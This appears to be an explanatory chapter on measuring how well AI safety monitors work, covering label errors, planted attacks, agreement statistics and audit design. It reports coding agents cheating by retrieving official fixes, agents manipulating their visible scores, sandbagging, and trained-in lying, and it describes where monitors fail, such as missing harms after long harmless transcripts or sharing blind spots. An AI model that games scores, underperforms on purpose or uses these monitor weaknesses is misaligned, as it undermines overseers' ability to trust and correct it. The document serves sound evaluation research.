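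Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, studied a task that requires this kind of reconstruction. They gave coding agents real bugs from public software projects and looked for agents that cheated by finding the official fix. Their rules let an agent look at earlier versions of the code but not later ones, which could contain the fix. An allowed command and a forbidden one can differ only in the version's identifier, so a reviewer must know where that version belongs in the project's history. The rules allow an agent to list the project's branches only if its reasoning shows no intent to cheat, so the reviewer again faces the problem of hidden intentions.

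Some evidence may be missing from the transcript. A log might record that the agent ran a script without recording what the script did, or it might omit the agent's reasoning. Sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, can leave no trace because a deliberately weak answer may look like an ordinary one. The reviewer would need a second run for comparison, in which the agent had no reason to hold back.

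Long transcripts make this harder. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, cites an experiment in which leading AI monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. That is roughly 600,000 words of ordinary prose, which would take a person about 40 hours to read, and fatigue and the rarity of harms would also cause lapses.

Companies therefore show people only a small selection. In the offline monitoring that GovAI describes, after the agent has acted, human reviewers examine what a monitor flagged, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. Additional automated filters after the monitor can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person.

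The success rates of these steps multiply, so if a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those and the reviewers recognise 75% of the attacks that reach them, the company catches 54%. GovAI recommends publishing the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The second figure would measure the reviewers' sensitivity.

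### When people and models agree about cheating

Ludwig and colleagues used a panel of three language models to detect cheating by voting on each transcript. To validate the panel, two of the researchers reviewed 400 transcripts from one agent, covering 100 tasks in four settings. Their verdicts matched the panel's in 87.8% of transcripts on whether the agent had tried to cheat, and in 82.3% on whether it had succeeded. The table shows how many successes the panel and the researchers each found per 100 transcripts, with kappa calculated from the published figures. In the "told not to cheat" settings, the prompt required the agent to write its own solution.

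| Setting | Both | Only people | Only models | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, internet | 86 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 93% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary prompt, no internet | 12 | 12 | 18 | 58 | 70% | 0.24 |
| Told not to cheat, internet | 10 | 23 | 0 | 67 | 77% | 0.37 |
| Told not to cheat, no internet | 3 | 8 | 3 | 86 | 89% | 0.30 |

The people and the panel agreed least often, on 70% of transcripts, with the ordinary prompt and no internet. If the people were right, the panel caught only 12 of 24 successes, and 18 of its 30 flags were false alarms. If the panel was right, the people missed 18 of 30 successes. The table doesn't show which was right, and they could both be wrong about some of the 70 transcripts on which they agreed.

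In this setting, the transcript often lacks the deciding fact. An agent without internet access can't download the official fix, but it may remember it from training. Across all the tasks, the panel found that this agent had successfully used remembered code in 33.9% of its runs with the ordinary prompt and no internet, while every other kind of cheating almost never succeeded. Unless the agent mentions remembering the fix, a reviewer can only guess whether it recalled the code or worked it out, because two competent programmers can write the same three-line correction. A separate test, such as checking whether the model can write out the official fix when it sees only the bug's title, might help more than another reviewer.

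The instruction against cheating also seemed to work better when judged by the panel than by the human reviewers. With internet access, it cut successful cheating from 91% to 10% according to the panel, but from 88% to 33% according to the human reviewers. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers prioritized tasks whose labels differed between settings.

Nobody knows how well two people would have agreed on these transcripts, because the two researchers divided the tasks and each transcript has only one human label. The researchers may also have shared assumptions with the panel, since their paper sets out the panel's instructions.

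### Truth by construction

Experimenters can avoid relying on a reader's judgment by designing the task so that they know the correct label in advance or can calculate it with a program. This is truth by construction, and companies' synthetic attacks are one example.

Kezendirane built a task in which an agent checks orders against delivery records and sees a score. The score is the share of listed orders the agent has marked complete. The agent can raise it dishonestly by marking orders it never checked or by removing orders from the list. A program replays each recorded action, undoes any suspicious step in the final result and recalculates the score. The table shows three scripted runs with six orders.

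| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders handled correctly | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed all six but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Processed three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Processed three and removed the others | 100% | 50% | 50% |

All three runs have the same gap between the visible score and the real progress, but manipulation caused it only in the last two. The label doesn't depend on any rater's opinion. It still doesn't measure intent, and Kezendirane acknowledges that it can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

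Known answers can also reveal when a monitor gives a correct verdict but a bad explanation. In another version, the agent raised its score by adding orders to the list and completing them, a trick that none of the monitors' instructions mentioned. A small Llama model with the full log flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 honest ones, a perfect score on yes-or-no labels, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described the trick correctly but flagged none of the runs, because it did not classify the trick as manipulation.

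#### Matched pairs

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign response to the same request. A monitor that reacts only to an alarming topic will flag both, so each correct detection comes with a false alarm. Across 22 models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms.

The labels in this benchmark are not equally reliable. For code, the researchers used an existing collection with a secure and an insecure program for each task. For questions with known answers, they kept cases in which a model first answered correctly but switched to a wrong answer when a hint suggested it. These final answers are certainly wrong, but some of the switches may have happened by chance rather than because of the hint, as some did in Hopkins and colleagues' data.

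For harmful requests to a chatbot, the labels come from people's preferences between two replies. A preferred reply may still be harmful, as the clinicians' ratings of medical answers showed earlier. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, flagged 51% of the replies labeled benign, compared with 5% to 6% in the groups based on hints. Yang and colleagues attribute the many false alarms on safety violations to oversensitive monitors, but some of those flags may have been correct.

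For the last category, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task, two experts had to agree that the model had strategically aimed to appear successful. That is a judgment about intention, so Smith and colleagues' objections apply. The researchers acknowledge that the field lacks fully verifiable labels.

#### Tasks with a known best score

Even a perfect reader can't always find the answer, and Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well such a reader could do. In this test, an assistant serves several customers and sometimes tells one customer another's private details. A monitor sees only the request and the reply. If clean and leaking runs are equally important, then:

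best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of clean and leaking runs differ. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce exactly the same mix of transcripts, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

Suppose a customer asks for her stored delivery address and gets an ordinary address. If the test assigns addresses to customers at random, a reader can't tell from the reply whose address it is. TV is then 0, so the best possible score is 50% for a language model or a panel of experts. Human labels for these transcripts would be guesses even if the raters agreed closely.

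In other versions, some leaks are easy to see because the reply gives the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood type in place of an address. If half the leaks are like this, TV is 0.5 and the best possible score is 75%. If all of them are, a 20-line program scores 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence instructing the models to check for the right kind of detail raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. On the undetectable leaks they stayed at about 50%, which is the best score the formula allows. A monitor that scores 50% may therefore have done as well as possible or ignored obvious evidence, and we can tell which by comparing its score with the known best score.

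A second run can supply the missing evidence. Xu repeated the same request with a different customer's data in the system, so that a change in the reply would reveal the leak. The models averaged 90.0% when they had both replies and a rule for comparing them, but 50.4% when they had to imagine the second reply. The test doesn't cover sandbagging, but a reviewer who suspects it faces a similar problem and might also need a second run.

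Construction can also go wrong. For an earlier version, Xu wrote the pairs of details by hand, and two leading language models judged the clean and leaked ones indistinguishable. But a simple statistical test found a flaw that both models had missed. The leaked detail was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance by flagging large values. Fixing this overturned three of the study's findings.

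### Where planted cases fall short

A planted failure may not look like a natural one. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) used a language model to insert failures, such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions, which produced 2,904 test transcripts. The editing model sometimes invented the result of a command the agent had never run. A filter removed implausible transcripts, but subtler traces of editing may remain, and a monitor could respond to those instead of to the failure.

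Inserting a failure also doesn't establish how serious it is. In one session, an agent whose task was to fix a bug and write tests ran the company's whole production process, which changed data that was hard to restore. Several language models that knew about the inserted failure produced a reference severity of 8 out of 10, while the AI monitors' scores ranged from 2 to 7. Apollo Research adjusted the process for producing these references until it matched its staff's intuitions in 99 of 100 cases that they reviewed by hand, but cautions that the test still scores language models against other language models.

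An agent that misbehaves on instruction may also differ from one that misbehaves unprompted. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that had no access to the reasoning. The detectors' median balanced accuracies were 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models with trained-in lies. The researchers chose the trained-in lies too, so these results may not carry over to a model that starts lying on its own. Kezendirane cites similar evidence that monitors trained on instructed cheating often fail on cheating that emerges during an agent's training.

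Finally, an agent can still misbehave in a run where testers planted no harm. Nobody told the agent in Kezendirane's main study to manipulate its score, but replays showed that it tried to in 14 of 60 runs. If a tester had labelled all 60 benign, a perfect monitor's measured specificity would have been 77%. Ludwig and colleagues told their agent not to cheat but left it online, and human reviewers still found attempts in 33 of 100 transcripts.

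Apollo Research reduces this problem by asking monitors to grade each session only for the type of failure Apollo inserted, so an unrelated fault in the original session doesn't count. A tester can also have people read a sample of the supposedly benign runs, though these readers will find only misbehaviour visible in the transcript.

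## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Many safety test sets consist of real prompts and replies that people labelled years ago. Nobody designed these examples to have known right answers, so a tester who suspects that some labels are wrong has to recheck them. Which labels the tester rechecks can determine whether the monitor's score goes up or down.

### Rechecking a classifier's failures

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes two small classifiers that screen prompts before a chatbot sees them. After testing on public safety benchmarks, the developers reviewed 1,420 prompts on which the classifier's verdict differed from the benchmark's label, judging each against their own written policy. They blamed the label in 731 cases (51.5%) and the classifier in 648, and left 41 unresolved as controversial.

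Nearly all the label errors they found were harmless prompts labelled harmful. They judged the label wrong in 77% of cases where the classifier had passed a prompt labelled harmful, but in only 3% of cases where it had flagged a prompt labelled safe. For example, they rejected the label "harmful" for a request to paraphrase "I hate you" 20 times and for a request for a joke about men. With the corrected labels, the smaller classifier's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its F1 score rose from 90.9% to 95.3%.

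Its false alarm rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.2%. The developers attribute this to the larger number of prompts now labelled safe, since they confirmed that almost all the false alarms were false. But pooling all the prompts, the published figures imply a fall only to about 4%. The rest of the drop may come from averaging over benchmarks, some of which contain few safe prompts.

As a classifier improves, label errors make up a larger share of its apparent failures. For a good classifier, that share could plausibly be half. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and the classifier's errors are independent of them. A classifier that is right 80% of the time will disagree with about 22% of the labels, and the label will be wrong in 11% of those cases. A classifier that is right 99% of the time will disagree with only 4% of the labels, and the label will be wrong in 75% of those cases.

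The review is still weak evidence for the corrected scores. The developers judged other people's labels by their own policy, and some of the 731 "mislabels" may be correct under the policy that the original annotators followed. A benchmark's policy could reasonably forbid jokes that demean one sex, for example. The developers also left a multilingual toxicity test out of their evaluation because, under their policy, insulting a chatbot is not a request for anything harmful. If they applied that policy to a benchmark that labels insults as toxic, they would call those labels wrong only because the two policies differ.

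The larger problem is that they reviewed only failures. Reviewers could change failures to successes but not the reverse, so their corrections could only raise the score.

### When people and the monitor are wrong together

One of the monitors in the section on label errors makes some of the same mistakes as the human labellers. It has a true sensitivity of 85% and a true specificity of 98.5%. The table sorts the 10,000 items by human label and monitor verdict.

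| People's label | Monitor's verdict | Items | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 288 | 168 |
| Harmful | Harmless | 88 | 12 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 29 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 9,595 | 18 |

The monitor's sensitivity against the human labels is 288 out of 376, or 77%. Suppose experts recheck the 117 items where the monitor and the labels disagree, and make no mistakes. They find 78 wrong labels, 76 on harmless items and 2 on harmful ones. After they correct these, 302 items are labeled harmful and the monitor has flagged 290 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%. This is further from the true sensitivity of 85% than the original 77% was, even though every correction was right.

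The experts never saw the 120 harmless items that both people and the monitor called harmful, or the 18 harmful items that both missed. All 138 still count as successes. In a yes-or-no test:

true accuracy = agreement with the labels + share of items where only the label is wrong − share where the label and the monitor are both wrong

Here that is 98.83% + 0.78% − 1.38%, or 98.23%. A review of disagreements can measure the share added (0.78%), but not the share subtracted (1.38%).

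*HaloGuard 1.0* describes its corrected figures as a "conservative lower bound" because the developers didn't review every failure and counted the controversial ones as errors. The figures would be a lower bound only if the classifier and the benchmark's annotators never gave an example the same wrong label. To their credit, the developers publish the original scores next to the corrected ones. But they corrected only their own classifiers' scores, and reviewing rival classifiers' failures would probably raise those scores too.

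Other developers have drawn similar conclusions from their own classifiers' errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that some of a classifier's errors on five benchmarks were inspected, and concludes that the classifier raises false alarms less often than its scores suggest. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor in which AI agents argue over whether a reply breaks a written policy. The researchers examined the monitor's disagreements with human labels and found several violations that the annotators had missed. One was a chatbot's explanation of how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, which the dataset labeled "safe".

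*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes wrong labels mainly to annotators calling harmless prompts harmful, whereas the other two papers attribute them to annotators missing harm. Annotators may have made both errors, since the benchmarks only partly overlap. But a developer who looks for wrong labels among a classifier's failures can find only those that counted against the classifier, so these reviews can't show which error is more common.

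### Using models to choose what people recheck

A tester can avoid favouring one monitor by using other models to find the labels that need attention. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, did this for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 items from nine safety datasets. The datasets used different categories of harm, so the researchers drew up a common list of 15 and relabelled everything. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled each item separately. The researchers accepted the models' labels for the 20,133 items where all three agreed on whether the item was safe and on which categories applied. Trained annotators decided the other 12,327.

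This is fairer than a review of one classifier's failures, because the tested monitor has no influence on which items people see. The researchers also took care with the human labels by requiring annotators to pass an exam, reviewing a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves, and sampling new labels every day. But models alone supplied 62% of the labels in GuardZoo, which the paper calls "human-annotated". As with other schemes that send people only the disputed items, nobody checked the mistakes that all three models made.

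Unanimous models can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the 319 items where all the models gave the same answer, that answer was right 90.9% of the time. People disagreed on many of these items, so the error rate is probably lower for GuardZoo's clearer cases.

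Mo and colleagues don't report how many of the original labels changed, so we can't tell from their study how inaccurate the nine datasets were. Their results do show how much a monitor's score depends on the labelling scheme. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as released classified 70.0% of the test items correctly, and after training on other GuardZoo items it classified 88.2% correctly. Some of that gain must come from learning GuardZoo's categories and thresholds. Some may come from learning to reproduce the three models' mistakes, since the training and test labels came from the same process.

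#### What 23.8% means

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used disagreement with models only to find suspicious labels. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They flagged a question when at least half of the models that gave a readable answer agreed on one that differed from the official answer, which produced 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them by searching authoritative sources such as vulnerability databases and technical standards.

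It found that the official answer was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653 (65.4%). In 16 cases both the official answer and the models' answer were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. For example, one official answer gave 60 bytes, instead of 52, as the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46.

Berriche and colleagues stress that the 23.8% is a share of the flagged and checked questions, not of all questions. The 238 errors make up 0.5% of the 48,662 questions, but this is roughly a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged ones. If 1% of the unflagged questions had wrong answers, there would be about 475 more errors, twice as many as the audit found. The flagging method would miss an error whenever most models gave the same wrong answer as the benchmark.

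When a majority of models contradicted the official answer, the official answer was still right about two-thirds of the time. Replacing every flagged label with the models' answer would therefore have introduced more errors than it fixed. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the majority.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, took 25 items from each of six safety benchmarks without selecting for disagreement. Half of the items overall were harmful. Two models relabelled them under each benchmark's released policy without seeing the existing labels. The models' kappas with those labels were 0.89 and 0.87, so each disagreed with about 8 to 10 of the 150 labels, or 5% to 7%. This is much lower than 51.5% or 23.8%, but the figures are compatible because the higher two come from items that somebody already had reason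 to doubt. Hu's check could in principle count against any monitor, but it can't detect labels that the two models got wrong in the same way as the original annotators.

### Estimating the true labels from the votes

If several people or models have labelled every item, a tester can try to work out who is reliable without any new labels. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates and the true labels together. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, set out the procedure. (Two formulas in their paper contain misprints.) With yes-or-no labels, it works like this:

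1. Start with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with prevalence, π.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the chance that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 compares two products:

H = π × (chance of each rater's vote if the item is harmful, multiplied over all raters)

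N = (1 − π) × (chance of each rater's vote if the item is harmless, multiplied over all raters)

chance that the item is harmful = H / (H + N)

Suppose the current estimates put prevalence at 20%. Rater A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. A calls an item harmful and the other two call it harmless. H is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0288, and N is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.0256. The chance that the item is harmful is 53%, so A's label narrowly outweighs the labels from B and C.

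In the next round, a rater's sensitivity is the sum of the chances of harm for the items she called harmful, divided by the sum for all items. Specificity is calculated the same way from the chances that items are harmless, and the new prevalence is the average chance of harm. Jung and Lease use a simpler version that picks the more likely label for each item in every round.

The method can be useful when raters make different mistakes. Jung and Lease tested several methods on ten classifiers that judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. On three of four measures, accuracy estimates made without expert labels correlated closely with those made with them. A simpler method, which repeatedly scored the classifiers against labels drawn at random from one another's answers, typically did as well as Dawid–Skene.

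#### How a shared mistake defeats it

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once we know whether an item is harmful. Consider 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain an obvious harm and 100 a disguised one. Rater A is always right. Raters B, C and D catch every obvious harm, miss every disguised one and raise no false alarms.

| Transcripts | Number | A | B, C and D |
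|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm | 100 | Harmful | Harmful |
| Disguised harm | 100 | Harmful | Harmless |
| No harm | 800 | Harmless | Harmless |

The majority vote labels 100 transcripts harmful and 900 harmless. By those labels, B, C and D made no mistakes and A raised 100 false alarms, for a specificity of 89%. Step 3 then gives each disguised harm a zero probability of being harmful, because B, C and D all labeled it harmless and their estimated sensitivity is 100%. The next round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. It rates the only perfect rater as the worst of the four and estimates prevalence at 10% instead of 20%.

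The tester also can't tell from the votes that this result is wrong, because they are exactly the votes we would expect if B, C and D were perfect and A raised false alarms on 11% of harmless transcripts. Adding more raters with the same blind spot would strengthen the wrong conclusion. If A were the monitor under test and the other three were human labellers, the disguised harms that A correctly flagged would be counted as false alarms.

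*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that this weakness is general. It describes cases in which every judge is better than chance, but methods that assume independence keep making errors however many judges vote. Its alternative method adds a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together, and it did better than the older methods on three tasks, including toxicity. However, it could not settle the example above, because the votes are equally consistent with a blind spot shared by three raters and with false alarms by the fourth. *JABER* (2026) keeps both kinds of explanation open while collecting more judgments, so agreement can count as evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias.

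Kohli measured how much independent information a panel provides with a formula for the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel has 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if the errors had been independent. Dawid–Skene and weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when the researcher gave them the correct answers to learn from. The tester needs better information about some of the items and can't get it from any calculation on the existing votes.

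### An audit that can lower the score

A sound audit includes items on which people and the monitor agree. The tester sorts all the items into the four groups in the 10,000-item table above and draws a random sample from each group. New reviewers then relabel the sampled items.

The reviewers need an advantage over the first labellers, such as more time, specialist knowledge or the full record of what an agent did. Otherwise they may make the same mistakes. They should apply the policy the monitor has to enforce, and they shouldn't see the earlier label or the monitor's verdict. The tester should also shuffle the four groups together, because in a batch of only disagreements, a reviewer who knows the original label can infer the monitor's verdict.

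The tester then scales each group's results up to the group's full size, which avoids verification bias. In this example, the tester relabels all the disagreements and a sample from each of the other two groups. The reviewers make no mistakes and find about as many harmful items as we would expect.

| People's label | Monitor's verdict | Items | Relabelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
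|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 288 | 100 | 58 | 167 |
| Harmful | Harmless | 88 | 88 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 29 | 29 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 9,595 | 1,000 | 2 | 19 |

The estimated number of harmful items is 200, and the monitor flagged 169 of them, so its sensitivity is about 84%, close to the true 85%. The same figures put the monitor's specificity at 98.5%. They also put the original labellers' sensitivity at 89% and specificity at 98%, which the tester can use in the corrections for imperfect labels.

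Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group. Finding 2 harmful items in 1,000 is compatible with 2 to 69 harmful items among the 9,595. With sampling error in the first group included, the 95% interval for the monitor's sensitivity is about 67% to 92%. This interval is wide, but it excludes the 96% estimate that came from rechecking only the disagreements. If the tester relabelled 4,000 items from the last group and found 8 harmful, the estimate would be the same and the interval would shrink to roughly 77% to 90%.

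The tester could narrow the interval with less relabeling by sampling more heavily where missed harm is likely. A second monitor could divide the last group into riskier and safer items, and the tester could then relabel a larger share of the riskier ones and weight each part by its own sampling rate. The safer part still needs a random sample, because it contains any harm that both monitors miss. The tester could also rank the items with the small model described in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, which estimates from a classifier's internal activity how likely each verdict is to be wrong. An error in a "safe" verdict is always missed harm, and an error in an "unsafe" verdict is always a harmless item blocked. Estimating the two kinds of error separately produced better corrections than a single shared estimate in all 60 of the paper's comparisons.

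The last group contains so few real misses that even expert reviewers' false alarms can outnumber them, so a second expert should recheck every apparent harm there. Rechecking can only remove harms from the count, so the tester should also secretly add some items with known harms to see how many the reviewers miss.

Some items will remain unclear after careful review, like the 41 controversial prompts in *HaloGuard 1.0*. If people disagree about an item because their values differ, relabelling won't reveal a true answer. The tester can calculate the score twice, counting all the unclear items as harmful the first time and as harmless the second, and publish both results. To compare several monitors, the tester should group the items by the human label and every monitor's verdict, and score all the monitors on the same relabelled sample.
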